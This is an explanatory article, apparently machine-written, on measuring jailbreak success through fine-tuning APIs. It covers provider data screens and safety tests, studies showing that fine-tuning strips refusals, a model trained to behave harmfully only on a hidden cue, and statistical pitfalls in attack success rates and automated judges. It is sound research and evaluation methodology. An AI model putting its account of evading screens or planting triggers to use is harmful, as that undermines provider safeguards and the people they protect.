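# Reporting jailbreak success rates for fine-tuning APIs: metrics, the limits of black-box tests, and disclosure

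## How fine-tuning APIs work and what access they give an attacker

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests to write malware. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that its safeguards are meant to block. Someone with an ordinary chat account can attempt one only through the wording of the prompt. Some providers also offer a fine-tuning API, which gives customers a second way to attempt a jailbreak. It lets them train the provider's hosted model further without receiving its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers.

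Most customers fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as getting a fixed output format, adding specialist knowledge, or making a small, cheap model do the work of a larger one. Anthropic's July 2024 product announcement, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, gives the example of moderating comments on internet forums, where fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. But training that adds a skill can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. Researchers usually report this damage as a single percentage, whose meaning depends on what the provider does between the customer's upload and the finished model's answers.

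### One training job from upload to use

A training job is one request to fine-tune a model on one dataset, and the provider may reject the request. The customer first uploads a file of examples, each of which pairs a user's message with the answer the customer wants. The file can be short. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

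A provider can first try to stop misuse by screening the uploaded data before training begins. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how its Azure cloud service checks this data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and receives a message naming the categories. OpenAI also screens training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted the rejection notice and complained that the company's public moderation model had not flagged any entry in the file. The customer also said the same file had been used successfully to train GPT-3.5. This account is unverified, but if it is accurate, a file can pass OpenAI's public moderation model and still fail its private screening.

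Training runs on the provider's machines. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) explains that the service copies the base model (the hosted model before the customer's training job) and trains the copy, producing a fine-tuned model that only that customer can use. Customers control little of the procedure. Google Cloud lets them choose the number of epochs (complete passes over the data), the size of the adapter (which influences how many parameters training can adjust), and a multiplier on the learning rate. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each epoch and keeps the last three, so a single job can leave a customer with three somewhat different models.

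Some providers then test the finished model before the customer may use it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the examined answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was at fault. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and applies thresholds that customers cannot change. It logs only whether the model is deployable. These tests may also change over time. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same random seed and parameters. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

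Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, states that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful outputs, but it gives no measurements to support this.

A model that passes runs on the provider's computers, and the customer sends it requests much as they would to the base model. The provider can still intervene at this stage by filtering both requests and answers, as Microsoft does by default on Azure. When content exceeds a severity threshold, Azure blocks it and returns an error that names the category, though customers can configure these policies.

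The provider can therefore stop misuse at every stage after the upload. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the file they sent, the few settings they chose, a notice of acceptance or rejection, and the answers of a model that passed the checks. They cannot see the rules of the data screen, the requests in the safety test or any monitoring of accounts. A researcher whose job is rejected usually knows the category of the objection but not which examples caused it or how close the file came to passing.

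### Three levels of access

Fine-tuning APIs give users more access to a model than prompting alone, but less than published weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter.

| Access | What an attacker can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | The text of the request and, on some services, a few settings for how the model generates its answer | The weights, all training, filters on requests and answers, the account |
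| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the weights, indirectly, through training examples and a handful of settings | The training method, the data screen, any safety test, the filters, the account |
| Open weights | Everything, including the training method and the weights themselves | The terms of the licence, and the model as first released |

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones, and that policymakers should therefore give less weight to the distinction. The argument has good support where refusals are concerned, since both kinds of access let an attacker rewrite the behaviour that safety training produced. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because a provider that hosts the model can still tighten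 its screening, filter the answers or close the account, while a developer that has published its weights has no such control over the copies already in circulation.

### What Qi and colleagues found in 2023

The brief is based on an experiment in which the same researchers measured attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge (a person, rule or model) counts the answer as a successful attack. If a researcher sends 20 harmful requests to a fine-tuned model and the judge marks 7 of the answers as successes, the rate is 35%.

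In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They tested the models on 330 requests that they wrote or collected, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The paper's "harmfulness rate" is the share of requests whose answers received a 5, so it is an attack success rate under a strict counting rule. For each dataset, the researchers used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) before and after training, so that the effect of a change in instructions would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

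| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one pass raised its complete failures from about 18 in 330 to about 105. Deliberately harmful data has a much larger effect, but this experiment was designed to represent a customer who had done nothing wrong.

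OpenAI's own check let all 100 harmful examples through, but a better screen might have caught them, since the GPT-4 judge gave every one the top score for harm. Even a better screen would not help with Alpaca, which has nothing harmful for it to find. The researchers also built a small dataset that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged, and fine-tuning on it raised the rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama-2.

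Defences at later stages also had mixed results. Qi and colleagues added refusal examples to the customer's data, a step that a provider could make compulsory. This cut the harmfulness rate after harmful training from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original model's rate. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the best mixture left the rate at 19.7%. Testing the finished model can also miss a problem. One model they trained to hide its behaviour scored 4.2% on plain requests but 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden cue.

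OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired services, gives September 2024 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used here, so nobody can repeat the hosted half of the experiment. According to the same list, even active customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform will be unable to create training jobs starting January 6, 2027.

### Later models

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in models newer than those Qi and colleagues tested. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, which gives stronger evidence than a single run, and tested the results on 440 unsafe instructions. Harmfulness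 rose substantially in every case, though by varying amounts. They also trained a hosted model, GPT-4o-mini, but warned that OpenAI's limited transparency about the process makes a direct comparison difficult.

Narrower data can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics, on code and on the SST2 dataset.

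All of these open-weight models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that the 2023 finding was not limited to two early models. They do not establish the success rate for a large hosted model in 2026, which has had different safety training and is protected by a data screen and filters.

### Why training weakens refusals

Part of the answer is in what fine-tuning optimises. Qi and colleagues write the objective, in the standard form, as

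$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the base model's weights and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. Each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and a desired answer *a*. Training adjusts Δθ to make the desired answers as probable as possible. No term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the objective doesn't penalize a change that helps with the customer's examples even if it also disrupts refusals.

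Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning damages safety so readily. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, and the other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Fraser and colleagues tested whether updating the weights was itself the cause. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those answers. The model ended up only slightly less safe than it started, while training on human-written answers had done far more damage. The cause therefore seems to lie in what is new about the data, in content or format, rather than in updating the weights.

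A model probably keeps its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activations before and after such fine-tuning and found that the two kinds of request remained clearly separable, while a measure of the tendency to comply went up. Separable activations show only that the information is still present somewhere in the network, and the model may no longer use it as before. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the forgetting account.

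Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by removing weights. They set roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero (about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion), which sharply reduced its harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Recognising harm and producing it therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, and refusal training leaves the mechanism for producing it in place.

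Other researchers locate the weakness in the refusals themselves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys proposals that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, that it resides in a sparse set of parameters, and that an aligned model occupies a "safe basin" that training on another task can push it out of. These accounts could all be true. However, the measurements of activations and individual weights come from open-weight models, because outsiders can't take them on a hosted model.

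### What a single percentage leaves out

A fine-tuned model's reported attack success rate depends on the test requests, the judge, and the score at which an answer counts as a success. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a test set with a larger share of those requests would give a higher rate for the same model. The rate before fine-tuning also varied in the same paper. GPT-3.5 Turbo started at 0%, 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, and the researchers attribute the differences to the system prompts.

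With a hosted model, the researcher also chooses whether to test the last saved copy or an earlier one, and whether to use the default filters or altered ones. Rejected training jobs are easy to leave out of the results. If a provider rejects nine jobs in ten and the tenth produces a model that complies with 80% of harmful requests, a paper can truthfully report a success rate of 80%. Counting every rejected job as a failure lowers the rate to 8%.

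## What an attack success rate measures

Counting rejected training jobs as failures can lower a success rate from 80% to 8% because the two figures measure different things. Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the "estimand". Two success rates with different estimands can differ widely even when the attacks work equally well.

### The estimand behind a percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use ideas from statistics and the social sciences to work out when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. All of them work at Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning. They imagine a team whose new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests while an older one succeeds on 40%. The new jailbreak succeeded more often in this test, but calling it the better jailbreak is a claim about requests nobody has tried and about what makes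 a jailbreak better.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often compare success rates that were measured in different ways. They give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one survive for three years. Doctors would ask whether the result holds for other patients. They would reject the comparison if the trial had measured survival over two years for one treatment and three years for the other, however many patients took part.

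In their framework, a researcher defines the estimand by stating a three-part threat model and a rule for counting. Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment can serve as an example.

| What to state | What it settles | In Qi and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which answers count as undesirable behaviour | Answers that fully comply with a request the providers' policies prohibit |
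| Distribution of requests | Which population the test requests stand for | Requests in 11 prohibited categories, in equal numbers |
| Conditions | What the attacker may do, know and spend | Fine-tuning, through OpenAI's API or on the researchers' own machines |
| Counting rule | How the results of individual attempts become one result per request | A request counts if its answer gets the top harmfulness score |

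With one answer per request, the estimand is a probability:

$$q_1=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[s(M(x);x)=1\big]$$

Here *x* is a random request from the distribution *D*, *M(x)* is the model's answer, and *s* equals 1 if that answer meets the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues treat *s* as an ideal, such as the verdict of an expert applying the provider's written policy. Experimenters rarely have access to *s*, so they use a judge instead. They also use a finite list of requests instead of *D*, and publish the share of those requests whose answers the judge marks as successes.

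### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, requires that each published rate be a sound measurement of its own estimand. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

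Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared their new attack with an older one on the open-weight model Llama-2-13B-Chat. The new attack, which samples many answers under varied generation settings, scored 89%. The older attack, which searches for text to add to the request, scored 31%. But the new attack sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, while the older attack had only one. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer.

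If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The gap of 58 points could therefore come from the number of attempts alone, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the older attack would also get 392 attempts, using variants it tried during its search.

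They then repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 answers per request under every setting. The one-shot rate (the success rate with a single sampled answer per request) stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily as answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

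Plain repetition also did nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues (2024) and sent each one unaltered to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer succeeded. The strongest jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. But the result is a good reason to ask anyone who reports a many-attempt rate how well plain repetition would have done.

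The same 160 requests also have a validity problem. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took this as evidence that OpenAI's policy was not holding. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found one that the model would clearly break the policy by answering, seven borderline cases, and two that were clearly harmless. A model can comply with most requests on such a list without doing much that its provider forbids. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can also make their measured success rates differ when the true rates are the same.

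Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar weakness, because nobody has calibrated the requests for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. This applies to Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more in some categories than in others. The finding holds for the 30 requests they used in each category, but another 30 might have produced a different order of categories.

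A researcher who wants to show that a safeguard can fail doesn't need a success rate. One clear failure is enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such demonstrations from their argument.

### One attempt, many attempts, every attempt

Let *p* be the chance that a single answer to a particular request succeeds. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

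$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The best-of-N rate is the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, averaged over all requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts even though no single attempt becomes more effective. They also point out that the formula need not hold for an attacker who learns from each failure. It could overestimate the chance of success on a hosted platform, where the provider may notice a run of harmful requests and close the account.

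The average depends on how *p* varies between requests, so the one-shot rate doesn't determine it. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives too high a result whenever *p* varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle the variation by assuming that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, fix the shape of the curve, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Under this assumption the best-of-N rate is

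$$q_N = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

When *N* is large, the share of requests that have failed on all *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N*⁻ᵃ. A small *a* means that many requests have almost no chance of success on any one attempt, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly.

An attacker might instead want a jailbreak that works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a success only if all *k* attempts succeed. For one request, that happens with probability *p*ᵏ, and the all-attempts rate is the average of *p*ᵏ over requests. Three invented test sets show how much results under the different counting rules can vary for models with the same one-shot rate.

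| How the chance of success varies between requests | One-shot | Best of 10 | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | Almost 0% |
| Beta distribution with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 | 20% | 46% | 3% |
| One request in five always succeeds, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a paper reports only the 20%, readers cannot tell these cases apart. In the first case, the model will comply with any request if someone asks often enough. In the last, its safeguards have a fixed gap that a provider might find and close.

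Real attacks can also change rank as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that randomly changes the spelling of a request and one that uses a trained model to write additions to it. The random changes had a lower success rate on a single attempt but a higher one within 15 attempts. On the open-weight model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they limited both to five answers per request. They had also changed how the first attack searched, so they can't attribute the whole swing to the limit.

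In another experiment, they used no jailbreak. Llama-2-7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times, their stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases found at least one for all of them, partly because some of the 100 answers were incoherent or off-topic. A judge has more chances to be wrong when there are more attempts, so a best-of-N rate is more sensitive to false positives than a one-shot rate.

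Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers often extrapolate. The simplest method estimates *p* for each request from a small number of attempts and puts the estimates into the formula, which tends to give a result that is too low. For example, a request with a true success chance of 0.5% will fail 100 times in a row about 61% of the time. The method then estimates *p* as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing a success. Feng and colleagues measured the error on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. When predicting the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request, the simple method was off by 12.0 points on average and the Beta model by 1.7. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted curve describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests,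 and may not carry over to another.

The evidence for the all-attempts rule is less direct. Monteuuis and colleagues report that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten successes instead of one. But in their main test, they put the same question to the judge ten times, and the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge. Their figures therefore measure how consistent the judge is, and provide little evidence of whether the model would comply ten times out of ten.

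Feng and colleagues consider the best-of-N rate the more accurate measure of risk, since attackers can automate thousands of attempts. That is persuasive when the attacker can recognise a success, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, but less so when the attacker lacks the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. In the experiments, the judge picks out the one success among *N* answers. Such an attacker has no judge, so the one-shot rate, or even the all-attempts rate, is closer to what they would experience.

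### Adding the training job

The framework of Chouldechova and colleagues covers attacks made through prompts. In a footnote, they say that measurement theory is also useful for attacks through model weights or fine-tuning APIs, but that these need a different setup, which they leave out. The setup below extends their framework for explanation only. It is not part of their paper or a published standard.

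In a prompt attack, the researcher varies the requests sent to a fixed model. A fine-tuning attack produces the model being tested, and three more steps take place before anyone sends a test request.

The provider may refuse to produce a model. Let *A* equal 1 if a submitted job produces a model the customer can use and 0 if a data screen or safety test stops it. The chance that *A* equals 1 depends on the datasets the attacker submits, so the threat model has to describe a population of datasets as well as a population of requests. The population of datasets could be one particular file or all files made by a given method, and an experiment with one file gives little evidence about the method.

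Training also involves chance, because the order of the examples and some of the starting values are random. Two jobs with the same data and settings can therefore produce different models, so the one-shot rate *q(M)* of a fine-tuned model *M* varies from job to job, whereas a prompt attack on a fixed model has a single one-shot rate.

Finally, the attacker or the researcher may choose among the models. They may keep the best of several jobs, or the best of the copies that the provider saves during one job. Depending on how they treat rejection, variation and choice, the same experiment can have any of these estimands:

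$$\text{per accepted job:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q(M)\mid A=1\big]$$

$$\text{per submitted job:}\quad \Pr(A=1)\times\mathbb{E}\big[q(M)\mid A=1\big]$$

$$\text{best of } m \text{ submitted jobs:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le m} A_j\,q(M_j)\Big]$$

The best-of-*m* estimand grows with *m*, just as the best-of-N rate grows with *N*. Someone can also combine the two by picking the best of ten models and then asking it each question 50 times. If "best-of-N" appears in a paper without a definition of what is counted, it could refer to answers, models or both.

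Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction for prompts that also applies to models. When a researcher tries a collection of jailbreak templates and reports the one with the highest success rate, that rate is partly due to luck if the same requests were used to choose the template and to measure its success. Measuring the chosen template on a separate set of requests removes this luck. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object more broadly to reporting one rate from one configuration of an attack, and want papers to also publish a measure of how much success varies across configurations. Their proposal is more important for fine-tuning, because training adds variation even when the configuration stays the same.

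### One invented study and three rates

Suppose a researcher prepares ten datasets by the same method and submits each as a training job. The provider rejects four. The researcher sends 300 harmful requests to each of the six resulting models and takes one answer per request. A perfect judge finds 102, 126, 150, 168, 174 and 180 successes, or rates of 34%, 42%, 50%, 56%, 58% and 60%.

| Reported rate | Calculation | What it describes |
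|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 of 300 | The most compliant model |
| 50% | 900 of 1,800 | An average accepted job |
| 30% | 900 of 3,000, with 300 failures for each rejected job | An average submitted job |

All three rates are accurate, and a paper could report any of them in its abstract, but which is most informative depends on who submits the training jobs. A determined attacker who can submit ten jobs, test the results and keep the best would end up with the 60% model. This attacker is realistic if rejected jobs cost little, and Microsoft, for one, doesn't charge for jobs that its data screen stops. If the provider closes the account after a rejection, the attacker may never reach the tenth job, and 30% is the better estimate. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data isn't looking for the least safe model, so the average over accepted jobs describes the risk they run by accident.

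A provider deciding where to invest would want the 30% split into 60% acceptance and 50% compliance, because another attack could reach the same 30% with 30% acceptance and 100% compliance. In the invented study, most jobs pass the data screen, so a better screen would be a natural response. In the other case, the screen already stops most jobs, but the jobs that pass produce models that have lost their safeguards entirely.

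The attacker could also keep all six models and send every request to each of them. The share of requests on which at least one model complies could then be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The six totals don't show whether the models comply with the same requests, so calculating the exact share requires each model's result on every request.

Choosing the best model raises the reported rate partly because, when models really differ, the best of several is better than the average. If accepted jobs produce normally distributed rates with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of six will average about 63% and the best of 100 about 75%, even though the attack is the same.

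The other source of the increase is luck in the test. Suppose all six models had a true rate of 50%. With 300 independent test requests per model, the highest of the six measured rates would average about 54%. With 30 requests it would average about 62%, and the researcher would report a "best model" that is no better than the rest. Choosing the model on one set of requests and reporting its rate on another avoids this problem. In the invented study, most of the 10-point lead is probably real, because the models' rates differ by much more than luck would produce with 300 requests.

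### How uncertain is 60%?

Now suppose that another researcher submits a single job, which the provider accepts, and the model complies with 180 of 300 requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every such score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. For results that are either success or failure, the standard error is then

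$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{300}}\approx 0.028$$

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 54% to 66%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value.

This interval applies to one population of requests and one model. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because they depend on which questions were included in the test, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the population. Claims about the wider population are hard to support for harmful requests, because researchers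 usually write the requests themselves or collect them from earlier papers, and it is seldom clear which population such a list represents.

Calculating the uncertainty for the attack means adding the variation between training runs. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives the general formula for a score that averages several training runs on the same test items. His own setting is reinforcement learning in a small grid world, but the formula doesn't depend on it. With *R* runs, *n* requests and one answer per request, it becomes

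$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{R\,n}$$

The first term comes from differences between runs, and the second from some requests being easier than others for every model. The last combines randomness in individual answers with the tendency of particular models to comply with particular requests. More runs shrink the first and last terms but not the second, because every run uses the same requests.

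Suppose that the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Measured values suggest that this is plausible. Ten runs of a small text classifier in *Persuasion Index* (2026) had a standard deviation of about 14 points on one dataset and 2 on another, and in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) the variation from training was roughly twice the usual sampling error. Neither was a test of safety. Under this assumption, 60% has the following uncertainty as an estimate of the attack's average success rate.

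| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 300 requests, no variation between runs | 2.8 points | 54% to 66% |
| 1 run, 300 requests | 10.4 points | 40% to 80% |
| 1 run, 3,000 requests | 10.0 points | 40% to 80% |
| 5 runs, the same 300 requests each | About 5 points | About 50% to 70% |

With only one training run, using ten times as many requests barely reduces the error. Using five runs halves it, to between 4.6 and 5.3 points, depending on how consistently the same requests are easy across models. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore usually pay for more training runs before adding requests, at least once the test has a few hundred requests.

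The interval for five runs is still too narrow because it treats the standard deviation of 10 as known. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate it from the same five runs, which give only a rough estimate. The standard correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to about 14 points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against the usual formula, which assumes many independent data points. It recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical ones for small or correlated samples.

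Repeated answers to the same request can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the researcher with one model takes five answers to each of the 300 requests. Treating them as 1,500 independent results would give a standard error of 1.3 points. But if the model always complies with some requests and always refuses the rest, the extra answers add no information, and the standard error is still 2.8 points. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each request first, then calculating the standard error from the 300 averages. In his example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four answers per request halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction between noise from resampling answers, which repetition reduces, and noise from the choice of questions,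 which it doesn't.

The same problem affects the intervals of Monteuuis and colleagues, whose formula counts 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each as 5,000 independent results. At a success rate of 50%, that gives an interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way. If the five results for each prompt always agreed, the correct figure would be 3.1. Related requests, such as translations of one question into several languages, need a similar correction. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on one popular test.

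Miller advises against making the model's answers less random to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and may even increase the variation between questions. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, it changes the conditions and therefore the estimand.

Comparisons between models are more precise when both models receive the same requests. A request that is easy for one model tends to be easy for another, so subtracting the results request by request cancels part of the luck in choosing requests. Researchers can measure the damage from fine-tuning this way, since the base model and the fine-tuned model can take the same test. Qi and colleagues measured a 26-point increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca. Even without pairing, that increase has a standard error of only 2.9 points, so luck in the choice of requests can't plausibly explain it. The standard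 error doesn't include variation between training runs.

Smaller differences between two attacks take many jobs to establish. If single runs again vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula that Reveron-Fonseca uses to plan experiments requires about 16 runs of each attack for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Recording only whether each run "worked" or "didn't work" can greatly increase the number of runs needed. In his experiments, about ten paired runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had learned its task would have required about a hundred.

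Acceptance rates rest on even less data, because each job contributes a single result. Six acceptances in ten submissions are compatible with a true acceptance rate from 31% to 83%, according to the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. In the invented study, that range puts the success rate per submitted job between about 16% and 42%, before allowing for variation in the models. The calculation also assumes ten independent decisions. If the ten datasets were near-copies, the provider's screen might treat them alike, and the researcher would have learned little more than from one submission.

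## How well automated judges decide what counts as success

The invented study in the previous section had a perfect judge. Real studies mostly use a language model or a trained classifier, because people take too long to read thousands of answers. These automated judges make mistakes and differ in what they count as a success.

### Not refusing, complying and being useful

Suppose someone asks a model for malware. The model might reply with a paragraph about how exciting hacking is, a program that doesn't run, or a program that works. All three answers are non-refusals. Only the two programs count as compliance, meaning an attempt to do what the request asked, and only the working program is useful for causing harm. Because every useful answer complies and every compliant answer is a non-refusal, a stricter definition of success can only lower the success rate for a given set of answers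 or leave it unchanged.

Many early jailbreak papers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, often by searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that this made many attacks look far more effective than they were. Another team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into a language with few speakers. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

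Their alternative, StrongREJECT, combines 313 harmful requests with a judge meant to measure usefulness. A language model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. The formula has no term for correctness, so a detailed and plausible falsehood can score well. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score doesn't show that the model gave an attacker anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

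To test the judge, they put 60 of the requests to four models using 17 jailbreaks, then paid five people to rate the answers. They treated the median rating as the correct one for each of the 1,361 answers. They also tested several older judges on the same answers, along with the classifier from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests.

| Judge | Average score minus human score, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
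|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 judge from Qi and colleagues | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge | +0.01 |

The GPT-4 judge's error of 0.21 can't simply be subtracted from the success rates in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. Qi and colleagues counted only top scores, whereas Souly and colleagues averaged over the whole scale. The answers in Souly and colleagues' study also came from prompt attacks, and a fine-tuned model may produce different kinds of answer.

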